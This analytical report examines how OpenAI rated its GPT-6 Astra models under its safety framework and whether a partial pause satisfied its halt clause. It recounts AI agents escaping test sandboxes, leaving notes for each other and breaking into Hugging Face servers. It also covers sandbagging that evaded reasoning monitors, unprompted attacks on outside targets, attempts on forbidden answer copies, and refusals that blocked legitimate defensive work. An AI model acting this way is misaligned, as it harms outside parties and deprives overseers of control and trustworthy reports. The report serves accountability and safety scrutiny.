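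The biology section of the Astra system card shows how the method works. OpenAI starts with the obstacles that would stop a novice from making a known biological weapon. It thinks one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that scientists pick up by experience and seldom write down. It therefore tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures and answer questions that are obscure to anyone who has not done the work. Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts do. In three of the four tests for High, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores.

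OpenAI then counts each refusal as a success, because a model that declines a dangerous question may know the answer. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. In a 60-question test of unwritten knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the 80 percent threshold. With refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as successes, it scored 90 percent. This adjustment can make a model look more capable when it is only more likely to withhold answers, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in some of Astra's scores to safety training.

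After the adjustment, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. Its clearest result was on virology troubleshooting, where it scored 56 percent even before the adjustment, against a threshold of 31. On a test about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45 percent after the adjustment, below the threshold of 54. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and said that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change that conclusion.

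This is a sensible way to handle an experiment that nobody can run, but it means OpenAI may restrict a model that could not have caused the harm. It also makes the published ratings harder to interpret, since "High" can mean either that OpenAI has demonstrated an ability or only that it could not rule it out.

### Excluding Critical with low scores

To exclude Critical in biology, OpenAI relies on the opposite kind of result: the model does badly on tests of skills that an expert would need help with when creating a new threat. Before Astra, it used three such tests, all concerned with biological design. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold on each:

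- Predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble properly: 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600.
- Picking out the protein that really binds to its target from five similar candidates: 7.6 percent, against 30.
- Designing DNA that binds strongly to certain proteins: better than a freely available design program in 13.7 percent of cases, against 90.

The second and third results are weaker evidence than the large gaps suggest. In the protein test, only one of the five candidates was a binder, so someone who knew that could guess correctly 20 percent of the time. The models were not told how many binders there were, and Astra scored zero. A score below chance suggests that something other than poor biology affected the result. OpenAI also found that some versions of its models had inferred the number of binders from a label in the test software containing "single_true". In the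 DNA test, another computer model judged the designs, so a good score might have meant only that the AI had learned to imitate that model's mistakes. OpenAI retired both tests with the Astra card.

Low scores can also come from sandbagging, when a model fails on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. OpenAI then checked whether a monitor reading Astra's reasoning could spot the questions it had deliberately got wrong. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of them, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

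Astra did this under instruction, and OpenAI did not report any sandbagging on the biology tests. But the finding matters more for those tests than for most others, because OpenAI relies on low scores in them to rule out a Critical rating.

### How close the models are in biology

For Astra, OpenAI kept the virus-assembly test and added three more. The new tests use unpublished results from laboratory experiments so that the model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI also ran them on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse dangerous requests. The table gives the better of the two scores.

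| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus assembly | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package themselves | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect what it does | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
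| Evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together | 9.40 | Not given | 12.58 |

Astra came closest to the threshold on virus assembly. A simple baseline using an existing protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the threshold. But Astra did no better than Sol on this test. The clearest improvement was on protein function, where Astra was still well short of the threshold.

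The thresholds are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI called them preliminary and wrote that setting one was "difficult" for each of the three new tests. It based those three thresholds on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test. Unlike the tests for High, the new tests have no direct comparison with how well human experts do the same task. If the correct threshold for protein function were 0.40 instead of 0.60, Astra's score would just meet it.

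The four tests also cover only part of the Critical definition. Novel design is one of five bottlenecks that OpenAI says an attacker would face. The others are creative ideas, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation. A test of predicting mutations provides little evidence about the second route to Critical, which is making a biological threat without human intervention.

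Outside testing of Astra was slightly less reassuring. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra was the first model it had tested that could design workable proteins within the test's limits on time and computing power. Astra also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice. Astra's average score on that test was 0.728, almost the same as Sol's 0.726.

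OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, High in biology and chemistry as well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it did slightly worse on the tests for High and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical. He doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident" that it didn't, partly because he worried about sandbagging. OpenAI had found that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

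SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes rather than a clear improvement. The model scored about 61 percent on virology troubleshooting, roughly three points more than its predecessor, but did worse on two other tests of biological knowledge and slightly worse at evading DNA checks. Its safeguards changed more than its abilities did. Earlier models had refused every request about evading DNA checks, but an early version of this one, tested without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, refused only 2.1 percent. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all.

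For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI began to examine some of the bottlenecks that the design tests leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of two new exercises. In one, the company Sequitur Research asked the model to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. This exercise is much closer to the second route to Critical, but OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it, so no score could have shown that the model had reached Critical.

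In the other exercise, two pandemic science experts used a version of the model without biological safeguards to look for ideas for new threats. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative ones. This is useful evidence against a Critical rating, but it isn't conclusive, because the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, while the Critical definition concerns help given to an expert. An expert could supply the creative idea and ask the model to solve the technical problems.

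OpenAI is preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. According to the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, the company was developing four detailed scenarios for Critical biological threats and had held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists that helped it expand a list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI turns that list into a safeguards standard for Critical before any model reaches that level in biology, the first model to do so will not trigger a halt.

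### How close the models are in self-improvement

In version 2, a model is High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below that level in September 2026. In one of the tests behind this rating, OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from OpenAI research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent, more than Sol did but below the indicative threshold for High, which OpenAI did not state.

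The other tests measured different parts of an AI engineer's work. In one, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single specialised chip. In another, it had five hours to improve an existing model's performance on a particular task. Astra beat Sol on the first test, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra could design and run training on the scale of the company's most advanced models.

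GPT-6.2 Astra reached High eleven weeks later, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached High "rather than dodging". OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" at that level, which does not rule out that an unreleased model had reached High earlier.

None of this shows how close GPT-6.2 Astra is to Critical. The GPT-6.2 card has separate groups of tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but its group for self-improvement is only for High. The card also includes other assessments for information. Even a perfect score at fixing bugs or speeding up a small training run would not show that a model was a superhuman research scientist, which is the first of the two ways to qualify as Critical.

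Release dates allow a rough check of the second way, sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If that step counts as a full generation, which took about 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI was moving a little less than twice as fast as in 2024, but one step is not enough to show whether it could keep up that pace. This estimate could easily be wrong, because release dates also depend on safety testing and commercial plans, and the models OpenAI uses internally may be further ahead. OpenAI could give a much better estimate by publishing its own measure of its research pace relative to the 2024 baseline it chose.

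## Astra in August and September 2026: the first model rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI's best-known training stop that summer was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. That pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in in July. The stop that clearly followed from Astra's abilities covered only work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and other work on the model continued.

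### July: the break-in and the two-week pause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no route to the internet. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks left notes for one another in an internal software service and found a way through it to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

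An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this, and agents running on Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. It also had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning during the test.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team had already noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test itself, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

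OpenAI has said repeatedly that Astra was not involved in the break-in. But in a separate intrusion on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model from the same family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research computing. OpenAI says this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Astra would behave, but it does show that a related model could get through OpenAI's internal defences nearly three weeks before the company announced its concern about Astra.

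OpenAI's first stops were emergency measures. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut off outbound network access from the affected research sandboxes. It also paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in and of models derived from it.

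The two-week pause applied to RL training on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's training. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI gave no start or end date. If the pause began within a few days of 20 July, it was over or nearly over when OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra.

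### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

OpenAI tested Astra in early August and concluded on the night of August 6 that the model might be Critical. It announced this the next day, before it had finished testing. It had taken the same cautious approach at the High level.

OpenAI wrote that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

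Whether the pause applied to an activity depended on where it took place, not on whether it would make Astra more capable. A training run that improved Astra's hacking could go ahead in an environment that met the requirements, while a harmless test in an older environment had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first news report, described the measure more broadly, as a slowdown in Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. It also quoted a White House official, who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

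Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### 18 to 28 August: the largest run waits

In a fuller account on 18 August, OpenAI said that some of Astra's training and testing now met the new requirements, but that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. It was moving safety and alignment work first.

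OpenAI also disclosed that its largest planned RL run was on hold. In the meantime, it was using smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) added that other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Forlini also wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI did not make that determination until two weeks later. When the article was published, OpenAI had written only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

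It is unclear how much Astra's abilities contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back the largest run. On 18 August OpenAI cited the break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. Eight days later, it listed the delay to its most advanced RL runs among its responses to the break-in. On 1 September it said it had held back larger runs "for future versions of Astra" while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment. Both the break-in and the evidence about Astra gave it reason to do so.

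OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. This was four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, so it was already training a successor when it announced the rating. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, and research use of its most capable models with code or internet tools | Hugging Face | Case by case, under new controls |
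| The research model that drove the break-in, and models derived from it | Hugging Face | OpenAI has announced no restart |
| RL training on its latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | Hugging Face | After two weeks |
| Work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Possible Critical rating | As each activity met the requirements; many were still paused on 18 August |
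| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Both | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated separately | Still on hold on 1 September |

Some later descriptions made the stops sound more complete than this. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who told reporters on 1 September that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". In a post that day, OpenAI wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

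### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and on attempts to attack real software, which its own experts supervised. The security company Irregular also tested the model.

Astra's most striking score was 100 percent on ExploitBench, one of the less informative tests. It achieved this even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, and has five attempts to build a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps.

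OpenAI warned that this result may be inflated by contamination, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. Even without contamination, a perfect score would not have shown that Astra was Critical, because the flaws were already public and the first condition for Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown ones.

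OpenAI therefore built a substitute test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra again succeeded much more often than Sol and produced far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks, which the test did not require. That discovery is better evidence for the rating than the 100 percent result.

Astra also beat Sol clearly on tests where memory of published flaws would help less:

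| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled files function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software similar to that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
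| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The CyScenarioBench results count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once. Astra's average success rate was lower, at 59 percent, but still 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. A lower cost could let an attacker with a fixed budget make more attempts.

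The expert-led tests came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and common research tools, then left it to find a way into the product without help. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself (subagents). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This made the tests more demanding than most security research with AI, in which a person points the model toward promising code and stops it from wasting time.

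One target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation, using several flaws it had discovered itself. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was a hardened operating system, where Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products and reported the flaws to their maintainers.

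These results show that Astra could defeat at least two well-protected products largely by itself. It had a little human help in the browser test, because it continued only after people noticed the missing protections and set a new goal. But they did not tell it how to reach that goal, and the second success was against software that the public uses.

Irregular's results fit the Critical rating less well. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results need not conflict, because OpenAI let Astra use the web and many subagents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". Because OpenAI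 did not name its targets, outsiders cannot easily compare them with Irregular's.

OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions for Critical Astra had met, though its summary follows the one about zero-days. That condition requires "many" systems, and two products are few, although Irregular's findings add several more kinds of software. The expert tests also support the other condition, which concerns novel attacks planned from a general goal. The evidence makes Critical a reasonable rating, particularly for a company that had decided to act before it was certain, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra could break into most well-defended systems.

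### Safeguards during development

OpenAI designed its safeguards to guard against malicious people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised, as the company's agents had in July.

Inside the company, OpenAI strengthened the isolation between its models and other systems. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted who could access them. New versions of Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents, and then go through a period of limited use before wider access.

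Monitoring was probably the largest continuing burden. Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest. It now required them for all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools, and whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions.

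OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI had used lessons from the break-in to make the monitors better at detecting that kind of behaviour. An agent that misbehaved in a new way might be harder to catch. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

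OpenAI therefore relies mainly on Astra's alignment, with monitoring as a second layer. To test that alignment, the company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest effort setting, Sol tried to get the forbidden copy in about 55 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered only two planted services and could not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

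The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got less reassuring results. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. Even so, the results suggest that its good behaviour depends partly on how clearly its instructions state the limits.

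### Safeguards for release

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The gap is much too large to be chance, but Sol was likely to do badly because OpenAI had generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks.

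An 8.5 percent failure rate would be high if refusals were the only protection, since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone. The version customers use also has filters that block dangerous answers, monitors that can pause a task, and stricter limits for accounts that seem risky. Four outside companies tested the complete system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company says it added protections against them.

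OpenAI's strongest restriction was to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at launch to a small group of testers. A spokesperson said the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack, which defenders commonly use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With access through the Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92 percent. The released model therefore still has the ability, and its safety depends on OpenAI choosing the right people for the programme and preventing anyone else from using their accounts.

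These restrictions also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had warned that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July. According to Forlini, it tried to use Anthropic's models against the intruding agents, but the models refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

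At its briefing on 1 September, OpenAI declined to say when it would release Astra. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The Safety Advisory Group had used an internal Safeguards Report to make its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The company published a summary of the report in the system card but withheld details that might help attackers. A spokesperson attributed the delay of "a certain number of weeks" partly to the pause after the break-in and partly to extra safety work on Astra, but did not say how much each had added.

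## Whether the Astra pause met the clause, and who could enforce it

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra after finding that the model might be Critical. It therefore complied with the halt clause only if it had already specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security controls. OpenAI neither quoted the clause nor mentioned such a standard in its four main posts on Astra, published between 7 August and 3 September 2026, so outsiders have to judge compliance from the controls it described and the work it let continue. A breach would be hard to punish, because the safety framework OpenAI has named to meet California's legal requirement is a different document that has no halt clause.

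### The models of July

The argument over the clause began before OpenAI announced anything about Astra. On 25 July, Fortune reported that several safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had already reached Critical, in which case OpenAI should have stopped developing them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased research model seemed to meet the definition. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

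Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, because they had spent a weekend trying different attacks and had combined several zero-day exploits. But Johnston saw how OpenAI might dispute that. One of the two conditions requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the break-in may not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

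The break-in better fits the other condition, which describes a model carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they worked out how to do it themselves. But whether Hugging Face's servers were "hardened" is debatable, so the experts' case was reasonable but not conclusive.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that no earlier model had received that rating.

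The rating made little practical difference for the research model, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by the day Fortune's article appeared. That halt was broader than the one OpenAI later applied to Astra.

### Pausing part of the work

The clause requires OpenAI to "halt further development". On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It said its measures were meant to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", using the clause's phrase for work it intended to continue.

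OpenAI's later descriptions fit this. On 18 August it wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and on 1 September that it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release.

Reporters mostly described a slowdown too. Axios wrote on 7 August that the framework required this slowdown, although the clause requires a halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said that OpenAI was pausing some internal work, and that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's measures with Anthropic's and said that "neither is stopping". It added that the leading companies had all settled on the milder word "pacing".

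OpenAI could defend the partial pause by pointing to the clause's purpose, which is to keep a company from making a dangerous model more capable before it can protect that model. A pause based on security requirements stops the least protected work. A monitored training run that continues on isolated computers is the kind of work the clause would allow once a standard existed.

OpenAI could also argue that the continuing work wasn't "further development", which version 2 doesn't define. Testing a model doesn't improve it, and a rule against making a dangerous model safer would be strange. But OpenAI wrote that the work that met the requirements included training Astra, and it did not say that this training was only for safety.

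A third defence is that, on a strict reading, the clause did not apply in August at all, because OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

OpenAI's own practice weakens this defence. In August it was already applying its strictest security safeguards to Astra because the model might be Critical, and it had long treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to apply High safeguards. It would be odd for the same doubt to trigger every precaution except the halt. If Astra was Critical when OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, the version it tested in early August probably was too, and perhaps some version in July. A company cannot act on an ability it has not measured, so 7 August is the fairest date from which to apply the clause.

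OpenAI's pause set conditions on Astra's further development and let work that met them continue, so it was not a halt in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI would still have complied with the clause if it had specified a Critical standard before the pause, because the clause would then not have required a halt.

### Whether the August controls were a Critical standard

The best evidence that OpenAI had a standard is how it ran the pause. To decide which work met the new security requirements, staff must have had some requirements to check it against. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks after the break-in, and defining requirements is very close to specifying them. It applied the strictest set to work with Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to any other work related to cybersecurity, citing Astra's possible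 Critical rating. If OpenAI had a Critical standard in August, this strictest set is the most likely candidate.

The public description of 7 August is much less detailed. For example, OpenAI promised "enhanced" protection for the model's weights and "additional" monitoring, which means more than before but sets no level that the new controls must reach. The list also included no way to measure whether the controls worked, although version 2 requires one for safeguards at release.

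OpenAI was more specific on 18 August. Someone could check, for example, whether it meets its 30-minute targets for handling alerts, or whether it follows its rule that breaking into one service must not give access to the internet. But OpenAI still did not say which attackers it should be able to keep from the model weights, or what share of harmful actions its monitors should catch.

The controls OpenAI announced on 7 August may also have been too narrow, because they mostly covered security and monitoring. At the High level, version 2 has separate standards for misuse, misalignment and security. A Critical standard would presumably cover all three, since the clause mentions both safeguards and security controls. On 1 September OpenAI said it had also strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after the break-in, but did not say what the thresholds were.

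OpenAI probably had a standard by 18 August that would count as specified, because the clause requires so little. The evidence is weaker for 7 August, because OpenAI wrote that day that it was still "implementing" the controls and did not describe them in detail. The table shows how long OpenAI should have halted development, depending on when it specified the standard and when the clause began to apply.

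| When OpenAI had specified a Critical standard | Halt required if the clause applied from 7 August | Halt required if it applied from 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 August, when it announced the new controls | None | None |
| By 18 August, when it described them in more detail | Up to 11 days | None |
| By 28 August, when it restarted its largest run | Up to 21 days | None |
| Not before it released Astra on 3 September | At least 27 days | From 1 September onward |

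If the last row is correct, OpenAI broke the clause whichever date the clause applied from, because the company released Astra and was already training a successor without a standard. If the second or third row is correct, OpenAI broke the clause only if it applied from 7 August, and the only breach was continuing some Astra training for a few weeks.

The public record cannot show which row is correct. OpenAI may have a dated internal document that settles this, but version 2 does not require the company to publish one. OpenAI could answer most of the question without helping attackers by stating when it adopted a Critical standard for cybersecurity and which kinds of threat the standard covers.

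### Safeguards during development

Whatever it had specified, OpenAI also needed safeguards that "sufficiently" minimized the risk while it developed Astra.

OpenAI has a good case for the period after 7 August. Besides the new isolation and monitoring, it had tests suggesting that Astra behaved better than the previous model, Sol. OpenAI simulated Astra's performance on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour as they did for Sol.

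Another test resembled the events of July, when agents left notes for one another. OpenAI gave its models a chance to find a message board that other agents seemed to be using. In runs where Sol found the board, it tried to communicate 84 percent of the time and took a specified unauthorised action 52 percent of the time. According to OpenAI, Astra tried to communicate 27 percent of the time and never took the action.

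The evidence on monitoring is less favourable. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly break out of a deliberately weak sandbox and disable a monitor while doing ordinary programming. Astra could hide this task from a monitor that read only its reasoning, especially when it reasoned briefly, but it never hid the task from a monitor that also saw its actions. In a separate programming test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1 percent of these cases.

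The UK's AI Security Institute found a possible reason for concern about future monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems at a difficulty the institute measured as 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. If a model can reason more without writing it out, a monitor has less to read. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall.

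These results do not show that the safeguards were insufficient. Astra hid its behaviour mostly when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI relied on isolation and good alignment as well as monitoring. But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so OpenAI could judge almost any such result good enough.

OpenAI also announced a conclusion only about release, not about the weeks of development before it. It wrote on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk "for release", and the system card describes leadership's decision that they were sufficient for the public launch. Development differs from release because the refusals and filters that customers face offer little protection against insiders or thieves.

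The case against OpenAI is strongest for the period before 7 August. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps until after the break-in, and the intrusion of 19 July showed that a related model could get through its internal defences. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to add safeguards for a model it forecasts will reach Critical, so the company was probably in breach if staff already expected Astra to reach that level. OpenAI has described its test results from early August, but the four posts contain no earlier forecast for Astra.

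### The update that OpenAI expected to make first

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it almost certainly did not. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it after Astra had neared the threshold. Neither OpenAI's post of 1 September nor its safety overview of 3 September mentions a new version, and on 1 September OpenAI still quoted the April 2025 definition of Critical.

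"We expect" is a prediction, so OpenAI did not break a promise by not making the update. But it had nearly 16 months to make it, and the missing update caused much of the uncertainty about the halt.

In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI published an account of the safeguards it was adding. In August 2026 it wrote that it was "applying the same principle" to Astra, and it might cite the earlier case in its defense. The two cases are not quite comparable, because in 2025 OpenAI could explain how it was meeting the safeguards standard that Version 2 already set for High models, but it had published no such standard for Critical.

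### The same weeks under the beta

Under the December 2023 rule, OpenAI could have continued work on Astra's capabilities only if the model scored High or below when tested with its protections in place. This would have applied whether or not OpenAI had specified a standard.

Astra would probably have counted as Critical before mitigations. Its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system suggest that it met the condition on novel attacks, which OpenAI did not change in 2025.

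The version that customers received might well have scored High or lower. With all protections active, neither the jailbreaks OpenAI already knew of nor systematic variations on them got Astra to produce a qualifying attack on ExploitBench. The new jailbreaks OpenAI found might have raised the score until the company blocked them.

But OpenAI was still building those protections in August, and its main internal safeguards, such as isolation, would not have lowered a test score. Unless OpenAI already had a protected version that scored High on 7 August, the beta would have required it to stop all work except safety work, wherever it took place. The partial pause would have been a clearer breach of the beta than of version 2. OpenAI could have avoided that breach only by manually adjusting the score to account for the isolation.

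OpenAI would also have needed "dependable evidence" that Astra would not start Critical-level tasks uninstructed. It could point to Astra's restraint in the ExploitGym test, but in the AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets without being asked. Those attacks may not have been difficult enough to be Critical-level tasks, but they make it hard to call the evidence of alignment "dependable". This is particularly so because OpenAI added a note to the system card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

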